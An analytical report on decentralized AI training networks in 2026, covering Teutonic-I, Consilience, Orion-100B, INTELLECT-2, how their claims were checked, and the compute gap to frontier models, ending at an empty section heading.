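After Covenant AI left Bittensor in April 2026, the network's co-founder, Jacob Steeves, rebuilt Subnet 3 as Teutonic. TAO Daily's *Teutonic Is Live. Const Is Cooking* quotes the plans Steeves posted on the chat service Discord. He wrote that Teutonic would train a model with 1 billion parameters in a week, instead of the three months the old team had needed, and one with 30 billion in a month instead of a year. It would then train a model with 1 trillion parameters.

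Steeves gave no date for the largest run. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* called the plan "a research-grade engineering challenge with a marketing-grade deadline" and put the run in mid-to-late May 2026, while the US securities regulator was reviewing a proposed Grayscale fund that would hold Bittensor's coin.

The subnet began with a small model of 0.9 billion parameters, based on the design of Google's Gemma 3. Its loss started at about 13, close to what random weights would produce, since guessing evenly among the 262,000 tokens in Gemma 3's vocabulary gives a loss of 12.5. After 372 evaluations, the loss had fallen to just over 5, which is still very poor.

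Steeves later wrote that Teutonic was working on a 24-billion-parameter "looped transformer", a model that runs the same layers several times, and TAO Daily's *Teutonic (SN3) Is Cooking a 24B Looped Transformer* treated the training as already under way. Teutonic does not appear to have released such a model. In May, TAO Daily's *Connito just released their whitepaper* said Teutonic had "just proved" it could train models of more than 80 billion parameters. The only finished model Teutonic has presented is about a tenth of that size, and work on it had not yet begun when that article appeared.

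That model is Teutonic-I, which came out of a contest held from 2 June to 10 August 2026. Its model card, Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, gives the exact size as 8.6 billion parameters, "marketed as 10B". It has less than a hundredth of the parameters Steeves promised.

### How the Teutonic contest worked

The best model so far was called the king. Any miner, Bittensor's word for a paid participant, could take the king's weights, train them further and submit the result as a challenger. Miners chose their own training text, hardware and method, but had to keep the model's architecture. Under the rules TAO Daily described in April, the king's owner received all the coins the subnet paid to miners.

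A program then tested the king and the challenger on the same passages, each 2,048 text tokens long. The blockchain record of the submission determined which passages it used, so a miner could not easily prepare for them. For each passage, the program calculated:

improvement = king's loss − challenger's loss

A challenger might have a lower average loss by luck, so the program drew 10,000 random resamples of these improvements and averaged each one. By default, the challenger became king only if about 99.9% of those averages were above 0.0015. A challenger with an average improvement of 0.005 would still lose if the value that 99.9% of its resampled averages exceeded was only 0.001.

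A model had to lower the loss by only 0.0015 to win, which means giving the correct next token about 0.15% more probability on average. But 190 successive wins on unchanged text would lower the loss by at least 0.285.

The contest held 2,163 duels, and challengers won 203 of them, or 9%. Dendrite Holdings released the 191st king, crowned on 1 August, as the best checkpoint. About a dozen later kings had each achieved a lower loss than the king before it, so the team must have judged "best" by another measure or on other text. The organisers changed the mixture of test passages during the contest, which could explain the choice.

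### Whether the contest counts as decentralized training

Each miner trained a complete model alone and exchanged no updates with the others. The work passed from one owner to the next, so the final weights contain training by many strangers. Training done on a losing challenger reached the final weights only if its owner improved it and won later.

Bittensor's own supporters used to distinguish the two approaches. Crucible Labs' *Bittensor Decentralized Training* (2024) listed Subnet 3 among "distributed training networks", where miners train one model together. It put subnets whose miners "independently train and submit complete models" in a separate group and likened them to Kaggle competitions, which are online data science contests. Under Steeves, Subnet 3 switched from joint training to submissions of complete models, a year after Subnet 9 had made the opposite change.

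Steeves told the Discord group that Covenant AI's original mechanism, which he said he had written, "forced everyone onto the same hardware" and left miners little to optimize. In the new design, he said, "the next update to the model is a competition". This is a reasonable defence of the contest as a way to find better data and training methods, since a miner with a clever idea and modest hardware can beat one with many chips, and nobody needs a fast connection.

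However, the design doesn't make very large models easier to train. A trillion parameters take up 2 terabytes at 16 bits each, more than the combined memory of the eight B200 chips in a Covenant-72B peer, and training needs several times as much memory as the weights alone. Since every challenger is a complete model, each miner would need a small cluster, which is the obstacle joint training is supposed to remove.

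### What Teutonic-I scored

Dendrite Holdings reports these percentages. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and MATH-500 consists of 500 competition problems.

| Test | Teutonic-I | Quasar 10B | Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 75.3 | 49.6 | 67.1 |
| ARC-Challenge | 63.8 | 41.9 | 56.8 |
| ARC-Easy | 85.0 | 63.0 | 80.9 |
| PIQA | 82.8 | 69.9 | 81.6 |
| HellaSwag | 79.4 | 62.4 | 80.6 |
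| OpenBookQA | 49.0 | 35.4 | 44.0 |
| BBH | 49.5 | 31.3 | 46.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 49.6 | 41.0 | 49.4 |
| WinoGrande | 77.4 | 56.3 | 75.9 |
| GPQA | 34.0 | 25.8 | 30.0 |
| MATH-500 | 39.4 | 0.0 | 20.8 |
| Average | 62.3 | 43.3 | 57.6 |

Teutonic-I has less than an eighth as many parameters as Covenant-72B but beat it on every test except HellaSwag. It is the better model on these figures, and it is far cheaper to run.

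Teutonic-I's lead over Covenant-72B may be smaller than it looks. On the seven tests that Lidin and colleagues also used, the scores listed for Covenant-72B match their results without solved examples in the prompt. Dendrite Holdings doesn't state how many examples Teutonic-I received. Five examples raised INTELLECT-1's MMLU score by almost five points, so a difference in prompting could account for over half of the eight-point gap on that test. Dendrite's model card also doesn't name the 12 datasets in the contest or report any check for benchmark questions in the training text. Dendrite acknowledges in the card that the files for splitting text into tokens are missing and that the model can't be used properly without them.

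It is also unclear which model the contest started from. Around the start of the contest, Victor reported in the news round-up *Bittensor This Week* that Subnet 3 was training "Quasar" models designed by another subnet, beginning with one of 10 billion parameters. Teutonic-I has the Quasar architecture. If the Quasar 10B in the table was the first king, the contest started from a model that already scored 49.6% on MMLU and whose training someone else had paid for. CortexLM's *Teutonic-1-Chat-Preview*, a chat version of the model, describes the architecture as part of the lineage of Qwen3.5, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. A developer can copy an architecture without copying any weights, so this doesn't show that Teutonic-I was built on Alibaba's weights. But Dendrite Holdings doesn't report the first king's weights, the number of text tokens or the training compute, so no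 one can work out how much of the model's ability came from the contest.

A larger model has reached the stage of a starting checkpoint. *Teutonic-II 110B Genesis*, greyAll's copy of that checkpoint from August 2026, describes a model with 110 billion parameters, random weights and no pretraining. The model is a mixture of experts, meaning that most of its layers contain many alternative blocks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each text token. Each of these layers uses 8 of 256 experts plus one that is always active, so only about 7.3 billion parameters are active at a time. Training it on a given amount of text would therefore take slightly less arithmetic than training Teutonic-I, though every miner would have to store all 110 billion parameters. It is unclear how far the training has gone since August. The finished model would have about a ninth of the promised trillion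 parameters.

### Consilience stopped at 6% of its planned text

Nous Research announced in *Democratizing AI* that the first run on the Psyche network would train Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model, on 20 trillion text tokens. At six FLOP per parameter per token, that would take 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, ten times as much as Covenant-72B. The checkpoint that Lidin and colleagues tested had been trained on 1.2 trillion text tokens, 6% of the plan.

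Consilience used DeMo, Nous Research's compression method, which exchanges data at every step instead of every 30 or 100 steps. Each peer keeps a running average of its recent changes to the weights and converts it into a sum of waves, as JPEG does with pictures. It sends only the signs (plus or minus) of the largest waves. Peers start the next step while the results of the last one are still being sent.

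The model scored 24.2% on MMLU, no better than guessing. It had learned something, since it scored 76.1% on PIQA, where guessing gives 50%. But it scored lower than both Llama 2 7B and INTELLECT-1 on all seven tests, despite using about three and a half times as much training compute as Llama 2 7B and nearly five times as much as INTELLECT-1.

The training method could explain such a poor return, but so could the choice of text and the run's early end. Nous Research chose the training text to represent "the entirety of the creative output of humanity" and deliberately passed over collections that raise test scores. About a fifth of the text was FineWeb-2, a multilingual collection, while all seven tests are in English. The run also ended long before the late stages that usually raise a model's scores, including a phase of training on selected text that Nous Research had planned for a second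 version.

*The Next Phase of Psyche*, Nous Research's announcement, presents the run as a success that had "verified that we can train models over internet bandwidth" at a significant size, and explains the change of plan as a move "from provability to performance". It doesn't mention the target of 20 trillion tokens, and Nous Research never described the run as cut short. Lidin and colleagues still called Consilience "ongoing" in March 2026, but the Psyche Foundation, which publishes the checkpoints, had last updated the two main 40-billion-parameter versions in August 2025.

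The experiments that followed suggest that Nous Research had doubts about the training text. It used Psyche to train a series of 4-billion-parameter models on different mixtures, several of them containing the quality-filtered collections FineWeb-Edu and DCLM, to find a recipe for future models. This was a sensible use of the network, and probably a better one than training a slow-learning model on another 19 trillion text tokens. It also means that nobody has yet tested whether Psyche can sustain a run of the size first announced.

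### Orion-100B and the two-day run

In June 2025 Macrocosmos launched IOTA with a permissionless run meant to train a 15-billion-parameter model, with the layers split into five stages. Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, writes that the system "fell over almost immediately" from overload and attacks. The team went back to a test model with 1.5 billion parameters and had run more than 700 experiments on it by April 2026, using almost 15 trillion text tokens. Cruz calls the decision to go back unpopular and, in hindsight, the most important one the team made.

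Orion-100B followed in mid-2026. It has 100 billion parameters, more than any model in the earlier decentralized runs, but Macrocosmos trained it on only 1.1 billion text tokens over about two days before stopping to save money:

6 × 100 × 10⁹ × 1.1 × 10⁹ ≈ 6.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP

Orion-100B used about a ninetieth of INTELLECT-1's training compute. It processed one text token for every 90 parameters, while Covenant-72B processed about 15 for every parameter. At its reported speed of 9,000 text tokens per second, Orion-100B would have needed almost four years to process as much text as Covenant-72B.

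Cruz describes the run as a "system viability demonstration, not a complete model training run". The model's 90 layers were split into 16 stages, with three copies of each stage and one Nvidia A100 chip per copy. Compression reduced the data passed between stages by a factor of 64, from 140.6 megabytes to 2.2. While training, the network worked about 65% as fast as the same chips would have in one building, and 82% as fast during its best six hours.

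The 65% seems to cover only the training phases, which lasted 100 minutes on average. After each phase, the copies of each stage spent 22 minutes combining their weights. Including these pauses would lower the figure to about 53%. Cruz expects that combining weights every 100 steps instead of every 10 would greatly reduce these pauses without harming the model, but Macrocosmos has not yet shown this at 100 billion parameters.

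The conditions were also much easier than those of a permissionless network. All 48 chips were the same type, and Macrocosmos rented them in five US data centres. Their median upload speed was 856 megabits per second, about 14 times the speed Epoch AI assumes for a home connection. The project still lists mixed hardware, machines that can be withdrawn at short notice, participation by strangers and home graphics cards as future steps.

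Cruz's strongest argument is that more people could eventually take part. A Covenant-72B peer, with eight B200s, costs about $50 an hour to rent, by Cruz's estimate, while a single A100 for Orion costs $1.25 and a full set of 16 costs $20. Joining is cheaper, but the A100s cost over 40% more for the same rated speed, since 16 of them are rated at about 5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second and eight B200s at 1.8 × 10¹⁶.

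The publicity left out how little training the model had received. TAO Daily's *Macrocosmos' Orion-100B Raises the Ceiling for Decentralized AI Training* concluded that the run had beaten Covenant-72B "on every axis that matters", citing model size, cost per participant and the barrier to joining. Macrocosmos published no benchmark scores with its report and does not appear to have released the weights by December 2026, though after so little training the model would be of no practical use.

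### The 176-billion-parameter demonstration

Chutes, the Bittensor subnet that mainly runs finished models for customers, went higher still. Its method, Parallax, is designed for mixture-of-experts models. Each machine fully trains only its own share of the experts and keeps small approximations of the others, so it can process text without waiting for remote machines. The machines that train those other experts update the approximations in the background.

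The 176-billion-parameter run lasted 135 steps on four servers with Nvidia B300 chips, compared with about 186,000 steps for Covenant-72B. According to TAO Daily's *Chutes (SN64) Releases Parallax*, the Chutes team described the run as a test of whether training could start, the servers could synchronise and the loss would fall, and did not claim that the model would go on to train well. Victor nevertheless led a weekly round-up with it, calling it "the kind of milestone that quietly redraws what's possible".

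The team's smaller experiments are more useful evidence. A 20-billion-parameter model trained with Parallax on four H100 chips reached a loss of 3.190, against 3.199 for an ordinary model after the same number of tokens. A second run, on eight cheaper machines with help from home graphics cards, finished about 2% behind the baseline. Neither run was repeated, and the team did not compare their real-world speed with ordinary training.

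Chutes then turned to a recurrent model, a different architecture from the one used in the 176-billion-parameter test. In *A recurrent model trained decentralized, with no blocking*, Agar (2026) reported in July that the recurrent model had come within 0.6% of a centralized baseline, and called the work "an in-progress research direction rather than a finished system". Chutes does not appear to have released a trained model of 176 billion parameters by December 2026.

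### INTELLECT-2 and the division of labour

*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model trained by reinforcement learning on a permissionless network. Prime Intellect completed the model in 2025, and strangers' machines did most of the new computing, but the company started from QwQ-32B, which Alibaba had already trained to reason.

This kind of training is much easier to spread over the internet than pretraining. Outside machines receive the current weights, generate several attempts at each problem and send back the text. Separate training nodes then adjust the weights to make the higher-scoring attempts more likely. If two of eight attempts are correct and score 1, and the other six score 0, the average is 0.25, so each correct attempt counts as +0.75 and each wrong one as −0.25. If all eight get the same score, their differences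 from the average are zero and the model learns nothing from them.

Prime Intellect discarded such groups, so the network had to generate more attempts for every update. According to Epoch AI, more than 800 nodes generated these attempts, and together they used four times as much compute as the training nodes. About 80% of the new compute was therefore decentralized. The nodes generating attempts never had to exchange updates with one another, so the arrangement was more like SETI@home than Covenant-72B.

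They did have to download new weights, which total 64 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, so each download takes about eight and a half minutes at 1 gigabit per second. Asynchronous training lets machines keep working during the download with an older version of the model, often two to five updates behind.

INTELLECT-2 is good evidence that outsiders can supply computing power for reinforcement learning, which has become a larger part of AI training since 2024. Because it started from QwQ-32B, it is not evidence that they could have built that model, and only the improvement over QwQ-32B on the same tests would measure the network's contribution.

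### INTELLECT-3, Hermes and a change of business

Prime Intellect trained its next large model, INTELLECT-3, in a centralized setting, without outside machines. This model was also made by post-training, on a larger scale, with both worked examples and reinforcement learning. Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-3.1* describes a later version with 106 billion parameters, of which 12 billion are active at a time. This version received more reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and tasks for AI agents. The company released the model and its training software under permissive licences. The quality of these open models is not evidence about decentralized training.

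Epoch AI was more hopeful, writing that the success of INTELLECT-3 "paves the way for larger decentralized RL training runs". The software does tolerate delays between generating attempts and learning from them, as a scattered network requires. Whether Prime Intellect will use it that way depends on commercial as well as technical factors, and the company now earns its money by selling computing power and tools.

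Thomas, Müller and Karten (2026) report in *Rewriting Prime Agent in Rust* that Prime Agent, Prime Intellect's program for writing software, was downloaded more than 300,000 times between August and early October. They had it rewrite its own code using over 2,000 AI agents, which ran on GLM-5.3, another developer's model, through Prime Intellect's own service. Each customer the company gains this way makes a return to decentralized training less urgent, because a company with paying customers and ready access to chips has little need to recruit strangers.

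The Hermes models from Nous Research are further removed from decentralized pretraining. NeuronFeed's *What Nous Research does* describes them as post-trained versions of Llama, Mistral and other open models, downloaded more than 55 million times in total. When Nous Research moved on from Consilience, it planned to use Psyche to train a version of Hermes 4 on Seed-OSS-36B, a ByteDance model. Nous Research said it chose this model because it was small enough to run on a home computer and already better than the Llama models at reasoning and using tools. Psyche would therefore have post-trained a model that already had those abilities from ByteDance's training.

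## Who has checked the results

Nearly all the scores and run histories so far come from the projects themselves. An outsider could check them in four ways:

- test the released weights again
- train other models with the same method
- repeat the whole run
- confirm that the run took place as described, with that many independent peers

Passing one check doesn't mean passing the others. A model's MMLU score can be correct even if one company secretly did all the training, and it can be badly measured even if strangers really did train the model.

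Nobody appears to have repeated any of the large runs in full. The table shows how far the other checks had gone by December 2026.

| Model | Scores measured by others | Method tested by others | Record of who took part |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Seven tests, by Covenant AI | DiLoCo, up to about 1 billion parameters | Peers approved by the organisers |
| Consilience | Seven tests, by Covenant AI | DeMo, in small experiments | Solana blockchain |
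| Covenant-72B | Four tests, apparently by Dendrite Holdings | SparseLoCo, only in a stripped-down form | Bittensor blockchain |
| Pluralis-8B | None | Compression of activations, by Covenant AI's researchers | Pluralis's own database |
| Teutonic-I | None | No fixed method to test | Bittensor blockchain |

### Testing the weights again

Covenant AI has done most of the rescoring. Lidin and colleagues tested two earlier decentralized models, INTELLECT-1 and Consilience, under the same procedure as their own Covenant-72B. Covenant AI benefits if its rivals score badly, but the published settings suggest that the team was careful. It turned on a start-of-text marker that INTELLECT-1 had seen in training, and when Consilience wouldn't run on the program used for the other models, it found another that worked. The paper lists the software versions and exact checkpoints, so either rival could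 rerun the tests and dispute the scores.

The new scores for INTELLECT-1 are lower than those in the *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report*, probably because Lidin and colleagues gave the model no solved examples. The new scores therefore neither confirm nor contradict the original ones.

Epoch AI estimated INTELLECT-1's score at about 98 on its capability index, which combines results from different tests into one number. Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a small programming model that Alibaba trained with a similar amount of compute at around the same time, has a similar score. This suggests that training over the internet did not waste most of INTELLECT-1's compute. But Epoch AI relied on scores reported by developers, so it could not have caught mistakes in them.

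Dendrite Holdings' model card for Teutonic-I compares the model with INTELLECT-1, Consilience and Covenant-72B on 11 tests. Covenant AI had also used seven of these tests, and Dendrite probably copied the three rivals' scores on those seven rather than rescoring the models. The scores match Covenant AI's to two decimal places, except that INTELLECT-1's PIQA score is 77.73 instead of 77.37. The difference seems to be a typing error that swapped two digits, because the average Dendrite gives for INTELLECT-1 is correct only with 77.37.

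Its results on the other four tests are new. They appear to be the only scores from outside Covenant AI for the base version of Covenant-72B, and they come from the organisation behind a rival model on the same subnet.

No outside evaluator appears to have published scores for Teutonic-I or Pluralis-8B. Dendrite Holdings acknowledges that nobody has independently reproduced its results, and it left out the test settings an outsider would need to do so. Pluralis has reported only a training loss for Pluralis-8B, so there are no developer scores to check. It saved checkpoints to cloud storage every 500 steps, so it could presumably let an evaluator test the whole model without publishing the weights.

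Covenant-72B has no scores from outside testers, although producing them would cost little. Its weights fit on a single B200 chip, which rents for about $6 an hour, based on the price Cruz gives for an eight-chip server. Rerunning the seven tests would probably take less than a day.

### Trying the methods elsewhere

Google's DiLoCo method has the best record. Jaghouar, Ong and Hagemann (2024) describe their own open version of it in *OpenDiLoCo*. They used it to train a model across three countries on two continents, with the chips computing 90–95% of the time. They also applied the method to models with more than a billion parameters, three times the size of those in the original experiments. The researchers had not invented the method, but they went on to build INTELLECT-1, so they had a reason to hope it would work.

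Later researchers have used DiLoCo as a baseline for their own methods. *Unifying Local Communications and Local Updates for LLM Pretraining* (2026) compares it with GASLoC, in which each peer exchanges results with only one or two others at a time. On a model with 134 million parameters and eight peers, DiLoCo did worse than GASLoC when peers exchanged results very often, but slightly better when they took more than five local steps between exchanges. INTELLECT-1's peers took 100 local steps between exchanges, so this weakness would not have affected that run.

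*Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs* (2026) also includes DiLoCo as a baseline, training 1-billion-parameter models on 50 billion text tokens. The paper reports that its method, SPES, is competitive on several benchmarks and needs less memory and bandwidth. Researchers promoting a new method have little reason to tune an older one carefully, so such comparisons may underrate DiLoCo.

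The evidence for DeMo, the method behind Consilience, is thinner. *DeToNATION* (2025) extends it to models too big for one chip. In small experiments, the extended version learned about as well as AdamW, a standard training algorithm, and ran considerably faster at realistic network speeds. These results make it less likely that DeMo alone caused Consilience's poor scores, but they can't rule out a problem that appears only at 40 billion parameters.

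Nobody outside the group that developed SparseLoCo appears to have tested the full recipe. *SPICE* (2026), which proposes a competing method, tests a simplified version. Unlike in the Covenant-72B run, the copies of the model exchanged updates after every step and didn't round the values. In one set of tests, SparseLoCo's loss rose from 3.27 to 3.42 as the number of copies grew, which is like going from choosing among 26 equally likely text tokens to choosing among 31. The result adds to the concern that larger networks learn less efficiently, but it is weak evidence about Covenant-72B because the recipes differ so much.

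Obeidi, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous Low-Bandwidth Pre-Training of LLMs*, combined SparseLoCo with the kind of compression that Pluralis uses for activations. They found little loss of quality across several model sizes. Three of the five authors also worked on Covenant-72B, so this isn't an independent check of SparseLoCo. It is more useful as a check of Pluralis's method, because Pluralis's own large reference run couldn't measure how much compression reduces quality.

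### What a full repeat would cost

Covenant-72B took 6,190 rounds of about 21.2 minutes each, with an average of 16.9 peers contributing. At Cruz's estimate of $50 an hour for each peer's server, the chips for a repeat would cost:

6,190 × 21.2 minutes ≈ 2,180 hours

2,180 hours × 16.9 peers × $50 ≈ $1.8 million

Including the servers whose updates the validator rejected would raise the cost to about $2.7 million. Repeating the training run would not produce identical weights, since different peers would join and leave at different times, but it would show whether the original result was typical.

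A controlled comparison, which would train the same design on the same text in a data centre, is still missing. It might be cheaper. Avraham and colleagues list 40% of the chips' rated speed as the reference for ordinary training on H100s. If B200s also reached 40%, the run would cost about $0.9 million.

Repeating part of the run would cost far less than repeating all of it. Covenant AI published intermediate checkpoints, and the final phase, which trained the model on selected text, lasted only 90 rounds. An outsider with the same text could repeat that phase for about $27,000 and check whether the MMLU score again rose by 4.6 points.

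Pluralis-8B was a much smaller run. The same amount of compute would cost about $86,000 on A100s rented at $1.25 an hour, again assuming they work at 40% of their rated speed. Pluralis could extend its unfinished reference run to 60,000 steps for roughly $47,000.

Teutonic-I can't be repeated in the same sense, because Dendrite Holdings hasn't published a recipe for getting from the first king to the last.

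Nous Research used Psyche to post-train ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B into Hermes 4.3. It also released a centrally trained version, along with test responses, so outsiders can compare the two versions directly, though only for post-training.

### What a blockchain record proves

Each participant on Bittensor registers an identity, which works like an account number. The blockchain records when an identity registered and when it received coins, and these entries are hard to change later. Templar described them as "transparent, time-stamped records of contributions". For Covenant-72B, they are good evidence that the network paid many accounts over a long period.

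The blockchain records don't show who owned the accounts, where the machines were or whose hardware did the work. Lidin and colleagues counted at least 70 identities and called this a lower bound on the number of participants, because an identity can pass from one owner to another. But one owner can also hold several identities, so the true number could be below 70. Covenant AI claims only "20+ independent contributors" in the model card it published under the account name 1Covenant, and the blockchain records don't show whether those contributors were independent.

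The run's scoring system, Gauntlet, made some kinds of cheating difficult. For a sample of peers, the validator applied each peer's update to the model and measured whether the loss fell on a small amount of text. It also gave a peer a negative score if the update lowered the loss more on other text than on the text assigned to that peer, which discouraged copying.

This would not have exposed a single company that ran 17 servers under 17 identities and did all the work honestly, because on the blockchain it would look the same as 17 strangers. Nothing suggests that a company did this, but the records can't rule it out.

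Peers kept the updates in Cloudflare's online storage, not on the blockchain. If someone saved them all, an outsider could run a much stronger check by starting from one published checkpoint, applying the selected updates in order, and seeing whether the result matched the next checkpoint. This would require no training, but checking the whole run would require about 210 terabytes of files. A match would show that those updates produced the model, but not who made them.

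Nous Research similarly keeps the state of a Psyche run on the Solana blockchain, while the peers exchange their updates outside it.

### Whose machines trained Pluralis-8B

The lasting record of participation in Pluralis-8B is the company's own database. Peers listed themselves in a shared directory, where entries expired unless renewed, and a Pluralis program copied the directory at regular intervals. Avraham and colleagues report 330 contributor machines and 176 operators, but outsiders could check those figures only against the company's records.

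The public dashboard provided some independent evidence, because anyone could save a copy during the run. Avraham and colleagues showed that Pluralis was supplying 92% of the computing power on 19 May. The main wave of outsiders joined a day later, so this figure isn't representative of the whole run.

Later measurements suggest that the company still supplied more than half. Its 24 machines in the first and last stages each had a rated speed of about 504 trillion operations per second. If its 20 machines in the middle stages were the same type, its share of the network's total was:

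44 × 504 ÷ 39,749 ≈ 56%

According to the paper's summary, the 330 contributor machines did the training. The introduction adds "a small set of operator nodes", which probably supplied more than a small share of the computing power.

The contributors' machines may not have been mostly home computers. Most had consumer graphics cards, but Avraham and colleagues report a median memory of 504 gigabytes per machine, far more than a home computer usually has and normal for a rented server. Pluralis itself describes its runs as combining graphics cards in homes with machines from cloud companies and rental marketplaces.

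### Open projects are easier to check

Outsiders can examine these projects much more thoroughly than they can most closed laboratories. They can score a closed model's answers to their questions, but they usually can't find out its size, training text or compute, and they can't repeat part of its training from a checkpoint. Covenant AI published its model's weights and used mostly public text. Pluralis published its code and trained on a public dataset. Covenant AI also described its run in enough detail for readers to notice that the stated connection speeds don't fit the reported exchange times.

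Decentralized models have attracted much less interest than the leading closed models, which evaluators test constantly because so many people use them. Hugging Face, the site that hosts Teutonic-I, counted 181 downloads of the model in a month.

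## The distance to frontier models

People use the leading closed models more than decentralized ones largely because the closed models can do far more. Their developers used more computing power to train them and have faster machines available to train the next ones.

### Total training compute

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralized pretraining runs had used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP, about 1,000 times less than Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The rounded figure of 1,000 slightly understates the gap. Consilience, then the largest decentralized model, had used about 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP, about 1,700 times less than Grok 4.

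Covenant-72B has since raised the decentralized record:

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ 4.8 × 10²³ ≈ 1,040

Grok 4 was already eight months old when Covenant AI presented its model. Epoch AI still lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, though most developers of later models have not published enough to estimate their compute. Epoch AI also finds that frontier training compute grows about fivefold a year, with a plausible range of four to six. If that growth continued after Grok 4, the largest runs would have reached about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by December 2026, roughly 10,000 times the compute used to train Covenant-72B.

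The size of the data centres makes this believable. Epoch AI measures them in H100-equivalents, and puts Meta's Prometheus site at 760,000 of these in May 2026. The unit compares chips by their peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains. One H100 can do about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ such operations per second. If a run used the whole site for 100 days at 30% of that speed, it would take:

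760,000 × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ × 0.3 × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 3.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP

Meta needs part of the site for other work, so an actual training run would probably be smaller. The gap in late 2026 is uncertain, but it is probably several thousandfold and has grown since Grok 4.

According to Epoch AI, Grok 3 became the first known model above 10²⁶ FLOP in February 2025, and the trend pointed to about 30 such models by the start of 2027. Each would have taken at least 200 times as much compute as Covenant-72B.

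### How fast the machines work

Epoch AI also estimated the speed of Templar, the network that trained Covenant-72B, at 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, and that of a leading data centre, Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta, at about 3 × 10²⁰. The data centre is about 300 times faster, a much smaller gap than the one in total compute.

The figure for Templar looks about ten times too high. By the settings that Lidin and colleagues report, each peer processed about 11.8 million text tokens in a 20-minute round. For 20 peers, that comes to:

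20 × 6 × 72.7 billion × 11.8 million ÷ 1,200 seconds ≈ 8.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second

Using the average of 16.9 contributing peers and including the pauses for communication lowers this to 6.9 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second. Counting the average of 24.4 active peers, including those whose work the validator rejected, raises it only to about 10¹⁷. The network would have finished Covenant-72B in about six days at 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, but would have needed about 81 days at 6.9 × 10¹⁶.

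Epoch AI doesn't show how it got 9 × 10¹⁷, but another figure in the same survey suggests an error in the exponent. The survey puts the peak speed of Folding@home, 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, at about 30 times that of the largest current training networks. Dividing by 30 gives 8 × 10¹⁶, almost exactly what the Covenant-72B settings imply. If Templar had reached 9 × 10¹⁷, Folding@home would have been less than three times as fast.

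The figure could also be the chips' combined peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic, which is about 8.8 × 10¹⁷ operations per second for 24.4 peers with eight B200 chips each. If so, the survey compared Templar's theoretical maximum with a data-centre speed already cut to 30% of its own maximum.

The data centres have also grown. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists Colossus 2, a SpaceX site in Tennessee, as the world's largest AI data centre in November 2026, and puts a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia at 7% of Colossus 2's capacity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) gives the Huawei site 81,000 H100-equivalents, so Colossus 2 must have about 1.16 million. At 30% of peak speed, Colossus 2 would run at about 6.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second.

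| Data centre | FLOP per second | Gap using 9 × 10¹⁷ for Templar | Gap using 8.6 × 10¹⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairwater Atlanta, December 2025 | 3 × 10²⁰ | 330 | 3,500 |
| Colossus 2, November 2026 | 6.9 × 10²⁰ | 770 | 8,000 |

At that speed, Colossus 2 could do all the computing for Covenant-72B in about 12 minutes. Templar, at its average speed, would need about 230 years to do the computing for Grok 4.

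Even these figures understate the frontier companies' advantage, because those companies can spread a training run over several sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes how each site would process a share of every batch and then exchange results with the others. Methods that let strangers train together over slow connections can also help a company whose data centres are far apart.

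### What the models can do

Few published tests cover both Covenant-72B and the newest frontier models, but its MMLU score can be compared with those of older ones. Covenant-72B-Chat, a decentralized model from 2026, scored 67.4% with five examples in the prompt. That is slightly below the 70.0% that OpenAI reported in March 2023 for GPT-3.5, a frontier model from 2022. OpenAI also reported 86.4% for GPT-4. Both OpenAI scores used five examples as well.

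Epoch AI's capability index makes it possible to compare models across a longer period. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. These are scores that Epoch AI published from its data of 1 September 2026:

| Model | Released | Weights | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | November 2024 | Open | 100.2 |
| Llama 2 70B | July 2023 | Open | 113.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | April 2024 | Open | 116.3 |
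| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Closed | 126.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | September 2024 | Open | 129.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | April 2026 | Open | 142.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | Open | 148.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | Closed | 158.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | Closed | 162.5 |

This data doesn't include Covenant-72B, but Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 8B score about the same as it does on MMLU, which suggests its index would be roughly 114 to 116. That would put it about 32 points below Kimi K2.5, an open model released two months earlier, and more than 40 below GPT-5.4 Pro. Gemma 4 31B, which Google released a month after Covenant-72B, has less than half as many parameters and scores at least 26 points above that estimate.

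Covenant-72B was at least 36 months behind the frontier, since GPT-4 was already well ahead of it in March 2023. A better estimate is about 40 months, based on GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 Turbo has an index of 113.0, and OpenAI launched ChatGPT with a version of GPT-3.5 in November 2022. Covenant-72B was about 32 months behind open models, counting from the release of Llama 2 70B in July 2023.

These estimates depend on the stand-ins, and the index is imprecise for older models. Its 90% interval for Llama 2 70B runs from 106.0 to 117.5, and Epoch AI gives the model 116.8 in another dataset. But GPT-4's interval starts at 120.8, so a three-year lag doesn't depend on the exact score.

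The index also gives a rough test of whether decentralized models are catching up. When INTELLECT-1 came out, it was about 40 points below the frontier trend. Covenant-72B, released 15 months later, was about 42 to 45 points below it. The uncertainties are too large to say that the gap widened, but there is no sign that it narrowed, even though Covenant-72B used eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1.

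### Why older tests make the gap look small

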